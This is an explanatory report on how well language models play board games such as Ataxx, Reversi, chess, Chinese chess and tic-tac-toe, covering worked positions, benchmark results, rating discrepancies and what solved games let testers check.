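| X clones to d1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| O jumps from f1 to d2 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| X clones to c2 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
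| O clones to e2 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

O's jump also left f1 empty beside two O pieces. O filled f1 on its first turn after the clone to e2, converting nothing.

No piece in Ataxx is permanently safe the way a corner disc is in Reversi. An opponent can convert a piece by moving to any empty cell next to it, so the piece is safe only while all the neighbouring cells are full. A corner piece is easier to protect because it has three neighbours instead of eight, but a neighbouring piece can still jump away and expose it again.

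### The bigger capture loses again

In this composed position there are two empty cells, d1 and d5. It is X's turn, and X leads 24–23.

```
    a b c d e f g
1   X X O . O X X
2   X X X O O X X
3   X X X X X X X
4   X X X X O O O
5   O O X . O O O
6   O O X X X O O
7   O O O O O O O
```

X can clone to d1, which converts four pieces and improves its margin by 9, or to d5, which converts two and improves its margin by 5. If X plays d1 first, it leads 29–19, but O then clones to d5, converts six pieces and wins 26–23. If X plays d5 first, it leads 27–21. O's only legal move is then to clone to d1, which converts one piece, and X wins 26–23.

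X has to consider what O would gain from each cell as well as what X would gain. Suppose an empty cell has *n* neighbours, all occupied, and both sides can clone into it. X would gain 1 plus twice the number of O neighbours, and O would gain 1 plus twice the number of X neighbours. The two gains add up to 2 + 2*n*, whoever owns the neighbours. The total is 18 for d5, which has eight neighbours, and 12 for d1, which has five. When two such cells remain and have no neighbours in common, the player to move should take the one with more neighbours, even if it converts fewer pieces now.

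This rule replaces search here, as the binary rule does in Nim. It is much less useful earlier in the game, when there are more empty cells and jumps keep opening new ones.

Late reversals happen in real games too. Bright's program also played SlimeWar, an open-source Ataxx program. With six plies left, each had 23 pieces. The lead of Bright's program then went to 10, 1, 5, −1, 6 and finally 5. SlimeWar was ahead 24–23 with two cells empty but lost 27–22.

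### What researchers know about Ataxx

There is very little research on Ataxx, and students did much of it. Cuppen (2007), in *Using Monte Carlo Techniques in the Game Ataxx*, tested a search based on random trial games against alpha-beta, the standard method for Ataxx programs. Alpha-beta is minimax that skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move. *An Interactive Tree Search Demo for Ataxx* presents another alpha-beta program, written for a graduate course in 2019. The hobbyists' *Ataxx information site* lists several open-source engines and reports that alpha-beta has given the best results so far.

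These sources disagree on how humans compare with programs. Cuppen wrote that computers had never been a real threat to most human players in Ataxx, because the game is so complex. Three years later Bright argued that people find the constant changes of ownership hard to follow, so a program that looks a few moves ahead should beat human intuition. Bright's program searched six plies ahead and then counted pieces. It beat *The 7th Guest* 35–14 and also beat SlimeWar, but these were single games against other programs and are not direct evidence of how programs fare against humans.

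*Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (Cohen-Solal, 2025) provides the best evidence on search. It compares search methods on 22 games, including Ataxx and Reversi. Each method had ten seconds per move and used the same collection of trained neural networks to evaluate positions. It played each game about 2,700 times against a selective search that keeps extending whichever line currently looks best. Scores run from −100 for all losses to 100 for all wins.

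| Method | Ataxx | Reversi | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta, all moves | −89 | −40 | −36 |
| Alpha-beta, only the best few moves | −43 | −10 | 14 |

A score of −89 means winning about one game in twenty. In Ataxx, searching every move to the same depth was evidently a poor use of ten seconds, and narrowing the search helped a lot. This does not necessarily contradict the hobbyists, because their engines can use evaluations that take much less computation than a neural network, which lets them search many more positions.

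### Slow and fast games

Greedy captures backfire in both games, but on different timescales. In Reversi, a corner taken on move 20 still belongs to the same player on move 60, and a wall of frontier discs can restrict its owner's moves for many turns. A player can therefore do fairly well by judging positions accurately. Look-ahead becomes decisive near the end, when few enough squares remain to calculate everything.

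Ataxx gives a player fewer lasting features to judge. A lead of ten pieces can disappear in a single ply, so a static evaluation means little until the current exchange of captures is over. The player mainly needs to work out who can reach the important empty cells and what the next two or three plies will do to the pieces around them. Cohen-Solal's results suggest that following a few of these exchanges much further also helps.

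A Reversi game ends after at most 60 placements, but Bright notes that an Ataxx game could in principle go on indefinitely if both players kept jumping.

In Reversi and Ataxx, a language model has to work out which cells a move changes, whereas a Gomoku move always changes exactly one. To look one ply ahead in Reversi, the model has to check up to eight lines and flip every enclosed disc, and any mistake gives it the wrong position for the next ply. In Ataxx, it has to check the eight cells around the destination and remember whether the old cell is now empty.

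### Language models at Reversi

BotzoneBench, which also includes Gomoku, Reversi and chess, is almost the only test of language models at Ataxx. Researchers have tested models more at Reversi, though the most recent work tests programs that models write rather than moves they choose.

In the September 2026 experiments in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Reversi programs with model-written rules and search scored 32% to 41% against the engine Egaroucid. Programs that instead used a network trained by reinforcement learning never reached 3%. The model-written rules scored only 5% to 7% against Stockfish in chess and about 1% at best against Kingsrow in checkers, but these opponents differ in strength, so the percentages do not rank the games by difficulty. Both kinds of Reversi program faced the same engine, so the gap between them is more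 informative. It suggests that language models can state useful Reversi strategy explicitly.

More search did not clearly help these programs. They scored 32% with 100 simulations per move and 40% with 1,600, but the reported margins were 6 to 14 points. *Overcoming the Weakest-Link Effect in LLM-Driven Program Optimization via Heterogeneous Edit Recombination* (2026) also has a language model write Reversi strategies and tests them against an "easy" and a "hard" scripted opponent.

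Writing a strategy is different from applying the rules. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested how well models follow formally written rules. On one version of Reversi, Gemini 2.5 Pro was fully correct 90% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B was never fully correct.

Zhou and colleagues ran the largest tournament of models playing Reversi themselves in 2025, with the same 20 models as in their Gomoku tournaments. Gemini-2.0-Flash came first with a rating of 1623 and averaged 15 wins in 19 games per tournament. If all the models were equally good, a model's total would typically be only about 1.3 wins away from the average, so this result is very unlikely to be luck. Most of the others won 8 to 11 games, too close together to rank.

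Success in one game did not carry over to the other:

| Model | Gomoku rating | Reversi rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 1620 | 1623 |
| GLM-4 | 1360 | 1590 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 1461 | 1586 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 1641 | 1466 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1670 | 1472 |

Across all 20 models, the correlation between the two sets of ratings is −0.03, practically zero. If a general ability to plan had decided both tournaments, models that did well in one should have tended to do well in the other. The games may reward different skills, such as spotting lines of stones in Gomoku and avoiding bad squares in Reversi. Noise also weakens the correlation, especially in Reversi, where the ratings are only half as spread out. Since the models played only one another, a model could have earned a high rating by blundering less, without understanding mobility or parity. These models date from early 2025 or before,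 so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

Earlier models often could not update the board correctly. *LogicGame* (2024) asked models to work out the result of a Reversi game, and every model in its case study failed. Most read the starting position correctly but then made mistakes when placing or flipping discs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to understand the general rules but flipped the wrong discs, while Llama-3-8B added whole rows to the board.

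In a still older experiment, Miller Noever and Noever had GPT-2 and GPT-3 write out games as lists of moves. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 20,000 human games and only prompted GPT-3. GPT-2's longest legal game lasted 43 of 60 plies and GPT-3's lasted 27. The games broke down when a model placed a disc on an occupied square or on one where it flipped nothing. A model that has learned which moves usually follow one another can reproduce good openings without planning, so good openings alone don't show the championship-level strategy that Miller Noever and Noever credited the models with. Neither model saw a board, so each would have had to work out the discs' colours from the move list. Later experiments with a network called Othello-GPT examined whether a model trained on such lists works out the colours internally.

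## What does chess test, and do puzzles and full games agree?

In Gomoku, Reversi and Ataxx, all pieces work the same way. Chess has six kinds of piece that move differently, and three of them (queens, rooks and bishops) can act across the whole board, so a move in one corner can expose a piece in another. Chess also has a different goal, checkmate, which is an attack on the king that the opponent can't stop. Having more material only makes checkmate easier, so a player can be a queen ahead and still get mated, or keep every piece safe and never win.

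### A fork and a lure

Some chess moves pay off within a few plies and others only after dozens. A game between two language models provides an example of the first. In August 2025, OpenAI's o3 played White against xAI's Grok 4 in the final of a tournament that McShane (2025), in *LLM chess*, covered for *The Spectator*. On move 16, o3's pawn on d6 attacked both Black's king on e7 and Black's queen on c7. Grok had to take the pawn or lose its queen, and it took with the queen. Material is in Shannon's points, and Black starts six ahead:

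| Ply | Move | Effect | White–Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White's knight goes from d4 to f5 | Attacks the king on e7 and the queen on d6 | 22–28 |
| 2 | Black's king goes to e6 | Escapes the check | 22–28 |
| 3 | White's knight takes the queen | Wins 9 points | 22–19 |
| 4 | Black's king takes the knight | Wins back 3 | 19–19 |

This is a fork, one of the first patterns that chess players learn. A player who knows the pattern sees the knight move immediately, and anyone else can find it by looking three plies ahead. If Grok had taken the pawn with its king, the same knight move would not have attacked the queen. o3 had also made a mistake four moves earlier, when it let Grok take its queen for a bishop.

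Slow plans are harder to show because the opponent usually has many ways to interfere, but this composed endgame is simple enough to follow to the end. White's pieces are in capitals, K and k are the kings, and it is White's turn.

```
    a b c d e f g h
8   . . . . . . . .
7   . . . . . . . .
6   . . . k . . p .
5   . . . . . p . p
4   P . . K . P . P
3   . . . . . . P .
2   . . . . . . . .
1   . . . . . . . .
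```

White has an extra pawn on a4, but Black's king is close enough to catch it. White pushes it anyway, to draw that king away from the other side of the board.

| Plies | Play | Pawns, White–Black |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | White's pawn goes to a5 and White's king to f6. Black's king takes the pawn. | 3–3 |
| 7–10 | White's king takes the pawns on g6 and f5. Black's king hurries back. | 3–1 |
| 11–23 | White's king escorts the f-pawn to f8, where it becomes a queen. | 2–1 |

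If Black's king stays to guard g6 instead, the a-pawn becomes a queen. Searching six plies and then counting material would show only that White had lost its extra pawn. A human player doesn't need to calculate 23 plies, only to notice that Black's king cannot be on both sides of the board at once.

### Testing one position at a time

The easiest way to test a model at chess is to show it a position and ask a question that an engine can mark. ChessQA, which Wen and colleagues published in October 2025, has 3,500 such questions in five categories, arranged roughly in the order people learn the game.

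| Category | Tasks | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 11 | List legal moves, or write out the position after up to 15 plies |
| Motifs | 6 | Find pins, forks, discovered checks and similar patterns |
| Short Tactics | 24 | Give the first move of a puzzle |
| Position Judgment | 5 | Pick the number closest to the engine Stockfish's evaluation |
| Semantic | 4 | Pick the expert comment that fits the position |

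Wen and colleagues found persistent weaknesses in all five categories. Grok's fork would fit under Motifs or Short Tactics, but the plan with the a-pawn would not, because the tactics questions use only puzzles with solutions shorter than six plies. Position Judgment comes closer to testing long plans, but a model can pick the right number without finding a winning plan.

ChessQA takes its puzzles from Lichess, whose puzzle collection is public, so models may have seen some of them in training. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) avoids this by generating new positions. A program plays the first six moves of a game at random, then lets Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. Stockfish at full strength looks for positions where exactly one move was best and the player missed it. The program discards positions where the best move simply takes an undefended or more valuable piece, which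 leaves about one usable position for every five games. The model receives each of the test's 100 positions in FEN notation, can write up to a million tokens, and must name the single best move.

The best model scored below 40% when Epoch AI published the test on December 10, 2025. Epoch AI's undated page *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists a best score of 79%, and its other results suggest it dates from autumn 2026. The Gemini 3.1 Pro model, released in February 2026, scored 51%.

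For comparison, Epoch AI gave five experienced human players 20 puzzles each. The best two, rated 2400 and 2035, got 75%. The other three, including one rated 2265, got between 40% and 50%. Judging by the models' scores, the puzzles given to the humans were about 5 points harder than the full set, so the best model and the best humans perform about equally well. With 20 puzzles per person, a score of 75% has a margin of error of about 19 points either way.

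Epoch AI replaced the first version of the test on October 14, 2026. An outside audit had found that several Claude models often ran out of tokens before submitting a move, which counted as a wrong answer. The new version prompts a model that runs out of tokens to answer immediately. Scores under the two versions are similar but not exactly comparable.

A model with a high puzzle score may not be able to play chess. *Generalization or Memorization* (2026) introduced KinGPT, a tiny model with 25 million parameters, trained only to solve chess puzzles. On a large set of beginner puzzles, it beat several openly available language models that had been specially trained for chess.

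### Playing whole games

In a full game, a model has to continue from positions that its own moves helped create, and no one tells it when there is a tactic to find. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) started with a weak opponent, a program that picks legal moves at random. More than 50 models played 30 games each as Black. The model could request the board and a list of legal moves, but was not given the earlier moves of the game. Reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%.

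Many models without reasoning lost because they failed to produce a valid move in time. Others followed the rules but still couldn't beat an opponent that played random moves. Qwen2.5-Max drew 29 of its 30 games, which lasted 197 plies on average, just short of the 200-ply limit. Almost any plan to attack the king should work against such an opponent, so these models evidently had trouble forming a plan or carrying it out. By contrast, o3 with medium reasoning effort won all 30 games.

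In *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), 13 models played more than 800 games under four sets of conditions. In Bullet, the model had to answer with a move and no reasoning. In Blitz, a model without built-in reasoning could reason in writing before it moved, and in Standard, a reasoning model did so. In Blindfold, the model saw only the moves so far and had to work out the position. Nearly all the models played poorly in Bullet, which suggests they depended on working through the position in writing.

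No model in ChessArena beat Maia-1100, a network that imitates amateur human players, but that result is now out of date. On March 5, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro won all six games against a stronger version, Maia-1900, according to ChessBench LLM, a public leaderboard for full games.

The best-known matches took place at Google's Kaggle Game Arena, which opened with a three-day knockout tournament on August 5, 2025. The models played from text alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, Grok 4 and o3 each won their quarterfinal 4–0 (Pinhata, 2025, *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*). o3 then beat Grok 4 in the final, also 4–0, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o4-mini 3.5–0.5 for third place (*OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final*). McShane called the quality of play "woeful", but a huge step forward from a couple of years earlier. The models usually opened sensibly and made their serious mistakes later.

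A knockout with four games per match is a poor way to rank players. Game Arena based its leaderboard on separate games instead, with more than 40 matches for each pair of models, according to Chessdom. Kelly reported for Google DeepMind that by February 2, 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 generation. Google scheduled a match between the top two models for February 4.

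More recent models appear on ChessBench LLM. It does not yet include GPT-6.2 Astra, but it does include GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version from September. These are some of its ratings as of November 15, 2026:

| Model and reasoning effort | Rating | 95% range | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium | 2037 | 1923–2152 | 60 |
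| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 1072 | 882–1261 | 62 |

The first five ranges all overlap, so the order of these entries is uncertain. Maia-1900 has a fixed rating of 1816 on this list, so the best models now play better than a fairly good amateur, and probably much better. They are still far weaker than a chess engine.

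### How errors add up

A puzzle requires a model to find one or a few good moves, while a 40-move game requires 40 adequate ones. If each move has an independent probability *p* of being a ruinous mistake, the probability of playing the whole game without one is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰.

| Chance of a ruinous error per move | Chance of none in 40 moves |
|---|---|
| 0.26% | 90% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 2% | 45% |
| 4.2% | 18% |
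| 11.2% | 0.9% |

A player who makes a disastrous move 2% of the time therefore still makes at least one in more than half of all games. The last two rates are the blunder rates Kolasani and colleagues measured for o4-mini with medium and low reasoning effort, respectively. GPT-4.1-mini, which does not reason at length, blundered on 31.3% of its moves.

Kolasani and colleagues counted a move as a blunder if it cut the player's estimated winning chances by at least 30 percentage points. They calculated those chances with a formula from Lichess, where *c* is Stockfish's evaluation in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn):

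W = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368*c*))

From an even position, a player has to lose about 3.8 pawns' worth to reach the blunder threshold. Losing a knight for nothing doesn't count, because it lowers the winning chance by only about 25 points. A player who is a queen down has about a 3.5% chance left, so they cannot blunder by this definition. The blunder rate can therefore make a model look better than it is if the model spends much of its time in lost positions.

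The assumption of independence is also questionable. A model may play quiet games almost perfectly and make repeated errors in complicated ones. If half its games carried no risk and the other half a 4% risk per move, the average would still be 2%, but about 60% of the games would be free of ruinous errors instead of 45%. An error also ruins a game only if the opponent exploits it. For example, o3 won the Kaggle game despite losing its queen.

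This calculation doesn't apply directly to puzzle scores. Each of Epoch AI's puzzles has only one best move, while most positions in a game have several good ones, so missing half the puzzles doesn't mean blundering on half of all moves. With medium effort, o4-mini chose Stockfish's top move only 19.5% of the time but blundered on 4.2% of its moves.

### Finding the move and winning the game

A direct comparison of puzzles and full games would give a model winning positions, check whether it finds the right first move, and then have it keep playing. Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026) did this in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* with Chinese chess, a close relative of chess. The differences include a general (the king) that cannot leave a small area called the palace and a cannon that captures by jumping over another piece.

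The XiangqiBench test uses 119 composed endgames in which Red, the model's side, can force checkmate in 3 to 11 plies. Pikafish, a strong engine, plays Black. In 106 of the positions, Black would have a forced mate of its own if it were Black's turn, so a wasted move by Red could lose the game. Twelve models tried each position three times, given the current board and a list of legal moves.

| | First move matched the engine's | Won the game |
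|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.1% | 22.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.9% | 9.0% |
| All 12 models | 26.1% | 4.2% |

GPT-5.5 would score nearly as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro on a test that marked only the first move, but it won less than half as often in actual play. Across all the models, attempts that began with the engine's move ended in a win only 13.9% of the time, and attempts that began with any other move ended in a win 0.8% of the time.

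Chai and colleagues call this the conversion gap. Much of it may come from errors accumulating, as they do in a full game. The typical mate takes nine plies, so Red must find four more moves after the first. A player who found each of these 61% of the time would win 13.9% of the time, since 0.61⁴ ≈ 0.139. The results for mates of different lengths fit this explanation. The models won 11.1% of the time when the mate took five plies, 6.1% at seven, 2.9% at nine and 1.8% at eleven, so their success rate roughly halved with each extra move by Red. Alternatively, the models may often have chosen the first move because it looked forceful, without having seen the rest of the line.

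The models could also try out lines on a copy of the board, but they had to supply both sides' moves themselves, so the lines show what they expected the opponent to do. About a third of the lines (32.3%) stopped at an illegal move. Where a comparison was possible, the defender's actual reply differed from the one in the model's line 49.3% of the time. Some of these replies were probably no better than the one the model had expected, but a plan that depends on the wrong reply can still fail.

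Gemini 3.1 Pro won 46 of the positions at least once but only 7 on all three attempts, so a single attempt per position would have been a poor measure of reliability.

These results come from unusually demanding positions in a game that models have probably read much less about than chess. Evidence from chess is more mixed. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tested models on 559 Lichess puzzles. They also had four of the models play Stockfish from eight common openings, and from the initial position as both White and Black. The loss per move is the difference, in centipawns, between Stockfish's best move and the model's.

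| Model | Puzzles solved | Median loss per move | Games lost by checkmate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.4% | 3 | 0 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 8 | 0 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% | 47 | 9 of 30 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5% | 71 | 14 of 30 |

The four models ranked in the same order on the puzzles and in the games. But when Lesort and colleagues improved the models' prompts, the puzzle scores rose without a clear improvement in the games. With the best method, Flash Lite's puzzle score rose to 33.9%, while its average loss in the games fell from 56 to 53 centipawns, which is within the noise. Both tests show general differences in ability between models, but advice on solving puzzles seems to help mainly with puzzles. However, the games stopped after ten moves by the model, so they would not have shown any later benefit.

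Puzzles and full games can rank stronger models very differently. On Epoch AI's puzzles, an OpenAI model released on December 11, 2025 (GPT-5.2, judging by the date) scored 60% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51%. With 100 puzzles, that difference could easily be chance. In full games on ChessBench LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro with medium effort rates 965 points above GPT-5.2 with high effort, after about 60 games each. One possible reason is that Epoch AI allows a million tokens for a single position, whereas GPT-5.2's games cost $1.34 on average, or a few cents per move. GPT-5.2 may need long deliberation to find moves that Gemini finds quickly. It may also play well in sharp positions but badly in quiet ones, and the puzzles leave out quiet positions.

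### Why the ratings do not line up

Different chess benchmarks give the same model very different Elo ratings. Kolasani and colleagues rated o3 at 758 with low reasoning effort. Its rating on ChessBench LLM is 1334. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, estimated its rating at around 1200 after the Kaggle final, according to The Independent's *Grok vs OpenAI*.

Elo measures only differences in strength, so every benchmark needs players of known strength to set its scale. Kolasani and colleagues used Dragon, an engine whose skill levels correspond to Chess.com ratings. ChessBench LLM uses a scale based on Lichess, with fixed ratings for the Maia networks and 400 for a random mover. The *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, which continues the work of Kolasani and colleagues, warns that even Chess.com ratings cannot be compared with those of FIDE, the international chess federation.

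Subtracting a constant does not solve the problem. ChessBench LLM also estimates FIDE ratings, and its estimate for Gemini 4 Carbon is 111 points below the Lichess figure, while for Maia-1900 it is 256 points below. The gaps between benchmarks also differ from model to model:

| Model | Bhaskar and colleagues, October 2026 | ChessBench LLM, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 2178 (high effort) |
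| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 1587 (high effort) |

Both columns use a Lichess scale. Their scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro are almost identical, but their scores for GPT-5.6-Sol differ by 484 points, far more than the margins of error can explain. In April 2026, a third list ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first with a score of only 1869 (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*).

The conditions of play account for some of these differences. ChessArena gives most models a list of legal moves, Kolasani and colleagues let the model ask for one, and Game Arena's text games provided no list. Benchmarks also differ in whether the model sees earlier moves and in how many invalid answers lead to a loss. Reasoning effort can matter even more. On ChessBench LLM, Gemini 3 Pro has a rating of 623 with medium effort and 1963 with high effort, so a rating is hard to interpret without knowing the effort setting.

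## What can a solved game check that an unsolved one cannot?

Chess tests grade moves with Stockfish, whose evaluations are excellent but still estimates. Nobody has proved whether White can force a win from the starting position. In a solved game, researchers have proved the result of perfect play from the starting position, so a tester can compare a model's play with that result instead of with an engine's estimate. How many moves the tester can check this way depends on how thoroughly the game is solved.

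### Three degrees of solution

The usual definitions come from Allis's thesis. Van der Werf and Winands, in *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards*, give them with examples:

| Kind of solution | What it provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-weak | The value of the starting position | Hex |
| Weak | A strategy that secures this value from the start | Gomoku |
| Strong | The value of every legal position, and how to secure it | Connect Four |

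A proof can establish which player wins a game under perfect play without showing how, as it does for Hex. In Hex, two players each try to connect their own opposite sides of a board, draws are impossible, and an extra piece never hurts its owner. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a piece anywhere, then follow that strategy as if moving second, and win. Both players cannot win, so the second player has no such strategy. Because draws are impossible, the first player must have one, but the argument doesn't identify any of its moves. The same reasoning shows that Black can at least draw in free-style Gomoku, but it took Allis's search to show that Black can win.

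The games in BotzoneBench that have no luck or hidden information are solved to very different degrees:

| Game | Solution | Value from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Strong | Draw |
| Gomoku without opening restrictions | Weak | First player wins |
| Reversi | Weak | Draw |
| Chess | Strong for endings with few pieces, otherwise none | Unknown |
| Ataxx | None known | Unknown |

Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 positions that can arise in play, so a computer can work out all of them in well under a second.

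Programmers have solved chess endings with few pieces by building endgame tablebases, which store the value of every position with a given set of pieces. The program works backwards, first listing every checkmate and then marking every position from which a player can deliver one as a win. A position in which every move leads to a win for the opponent is a loss. The program repeats these steps until it finds no more wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws. Complete tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings, as long as neither side can still castle. The endgame in which White gave up its a-pawn starts with nine pieces, but only seven are left once White's king takes the pawn on g6. From then on, a tester could grade every move exactly.

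Ataxx is probably unsolved. It isn't on the University of Alberta's *Solved Games* list, but that is weak evidence, because the list is old and includes Reversi only on a 6×6 board. Solving Ataxx would first require a rule for what happens when both players jump forever, since minimax needs a result for every line of play.

### How Takizawa solved Reversi

Strong players had long expected Reversi to be a draw. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved it. A proof of a draw has two halves: Black can always get at least a draw, and so can White. As in the Gomoku proof, each half needs only one good move per turn for the player concerned, which leaves out most of the game. Takizawa used a modified version of the engine Edax and proceeded in stages:

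1. List all the positions ten plies into the game, when 50 squares are empty. Counting rotations and reflections as one position, and leaving out those with no legal move, there are 2,958,551.
2. Have Edax estimate the result of each one for ten seconds, and for longer if it looks close to a draw.
3. Choose a small set of these positions that would prove the draw if the estimates for all of them were right. Takizawa needed 2,587.
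4. For each of the 2,587, look 14 plies further ahead, to positions with 36 empty squares, and choose a set of those in the same way.
5. Have Edax search the chosen positions to the end of the game. If a result contradicts its estimate, update the estimates and choose more positions. Stop when none are left to check.

In the Japanese explainer *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか*, Yamana (2024) suggests why Takizawa divided the game at these points. Given enough time, existing engines can search about the last 36 plies exactly, and their estimates for positions after about ten plies are very accurate. They are less reliable in the 14 plies between, so the program uses their estimates there provisionally and corrects them as exact results come in.

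Edax had to solve 1,505,367,525 positions with 36 empty squares. It searched about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in total, roughly a billion for each one it had to solve. At the speed Takizawa reports, a single 3 GHz processor core would have taken about 1,300 years. Takizawa ran the search on a supercomputer belonging to the company Preferred Networks.

Much of this time went on positions that looked clearly won for one side. Takizawa suspects that Edax misjudges positions that rarely occur in sensible games, which would make them slow to search. Skipping them would have left the result very well supported but unproven.

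A memory fault could in principle corrupt such a long computation. Most of it ran on machines with error-correcting memory, and Takizawa considers it extremely unlikely that any remaining error would overturn the draw. The programs and results are public, so anyone can recalculate a suspicious position.

The proof also provides a player that never loses. It looks up its moves in a table until 36 squares are empty, then uses Edax to calculate the rest. Takizawa says this only just meets the standard for a weak solution, because Edax still needs a lot of time for some positions with close to 36 empty squares.

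### Size is a poor guide

The position counts that Li and colleagues give for Gomoku, Reversi and Ataxx are simply 3 to the power of the number of cells, since each cell can be black, white or empty:

| Game | Cells | Ways to fill the board | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 3⁹ ≈ 10⁴ | Strongly |
| Ataxx | 49 | 3⁴⁹ ≈ 10²³ | Not known to be |
| Reversi | 64 | 3⁶⁴ ≈ 10³⁰ | Weakly, in 2023 |
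| Gomoku | 225 | 3²²⁵ ≈ 10¹⁰⁷ | Weakly, in the 1990s |

Allis could solve Gomoku about 30 years before Takizawa solved Reversi because threats in Gomoku limit the replies a search has to consider. Reversi has no equivalent that works throughout the game.

The formula is also a poor estimate of how many positions can arise, because it includes boards no game could produce, such as a Gomoku board full of black stones. It gives Connect Four, played on a 7×6 grid, 729 times as many positions as 6×6 Reversi. But Connect Four discs drop to the lowest free space in a column, so only about 4.5 trillion positions can arise. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, tried to list the positions of 6×6 Reversi and ran out of storage at 25 discs, when the list had reached about 4.5 trillion. The Reversi list was this long even though Takizawa counted mirror images only once in Reversi but separately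 in Connect Four.

Shrinking the board can change the result of perfect play as well as the work needed to find it. In Othello, neither side can force a win on the full 8×8 board, but Feinstein's *Perfect play in 6x6 Othello from two alternative starting positions* reports a 1993 proof that the second player wins 20–16 on the 6×6 board. The search took two weeks of processor time, covered about 40 billion positions and used only 70 kilobytes of memory. When the four starting discs were arranged in two single-colour columns instead of with matching colours on the diagonals, the second player won 19–17 and the search took five weeks.

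### What a tester gains

A tester who knows a game's value can work out the best score a model could get. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, had nine models play Nim from piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7, where whoever takes the last object loses. The second player can always win from this position. Each model played 100 games against a perfect opponent and moved second in half of them, so it could win at most 50. Six of the nine models won exactly 50, which was a perfect score even though a 50% win rate would normally suggest two evenly matched players.

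In tic-tac-toe, the best possible result against a perfect opponent is a draw. Li and colleagues therefore use the draw rate instead of the win rate for this game.

A tester with a strong solution can also identify each value-losing move, meaning one that turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Suppose X opens tic-tac-toe in the corner a1. O has eight possible replies, and only the centre, b2, keeps the draw. The other seven are value-losing moves because they turn a draw into a loss.

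| O's reply | X's next move | O has to block | X then plays | X threatens to win at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | a3 | a2 | c3 | b2 and b3 |
| c1 | a3 | a2 | c3 | b2 and b3 |
| c2 | a3 | a2 | b2 | c1 and c3 |
| c3 | a3 | a2 | c1 | b1 and b2 |

O can block only one of the two final threats, so X completes its line on the seventh ply. O made its mistake on the second ply, when the board held only one X and nothing looked dangerous. A player can avoid this mistake by looking five plies further ahead or by remembering to take the centre.

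In chess, a tester would have to choose a threshold for counting a move as a mistake, like the 30 percentage points that Kolasani and colleagues used for blunders. Tic-tac-toe needs no threshold, because a move either gives up the draw or doesn't. Programs can also work out the answers to test questions by themselves. The solver in *TTT-Bench* (2025), a set of questions about tic-tac-toe and similar games, looks for moves that win, block or create a double threat.

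This way of marking is strict but coarse. A move that keeps the draw counts as perfect even if it makes the next decision much harder, and no move in a lost position counts as a mistake. Scoring Reversi by the final disc margin would distinguish more moves, because a losing player can still affect the size of the loss.

Finally, knowing a game's value helps a tester check the test itself. If a model ever beat a supposedly perfect tic-tac-toe opponent, either the opponent or the program that applies the rules would have to contain a bug. No model did so in the 256 games that Li and colleagues ran or the 900 that Rada and Lisý ran. This check is useful in BotzoneBench because Li and colleagues describe their bots as optimal on the grounds that the bots beat the weakest 27% of other bots and draw with the rest.

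We can also check human analysis against a solved game. When van der Werf and Winands calculated the values of Go on small rectangular boards, they found several errors in the solutions that human players had published.

### Tic-tac-toe in BotzoneBench

Li and colleagues had eight models play 16 games against an opponent that moved at random and 32 against optimal bots, moving first in half of them. They published the results in February 2026, and the models are now at least about a year old.

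| Model | Won against random mover | Drew with optimal bots | Lost to optimal bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15 of 16 | 32 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12 of 16 | 31 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 of 16 | 19 | 13 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 13 of 16 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 16 | 15 | 17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 16 | 7 | 25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9 of 16 | 3 | 29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8 of 16 | 1 | 31 |

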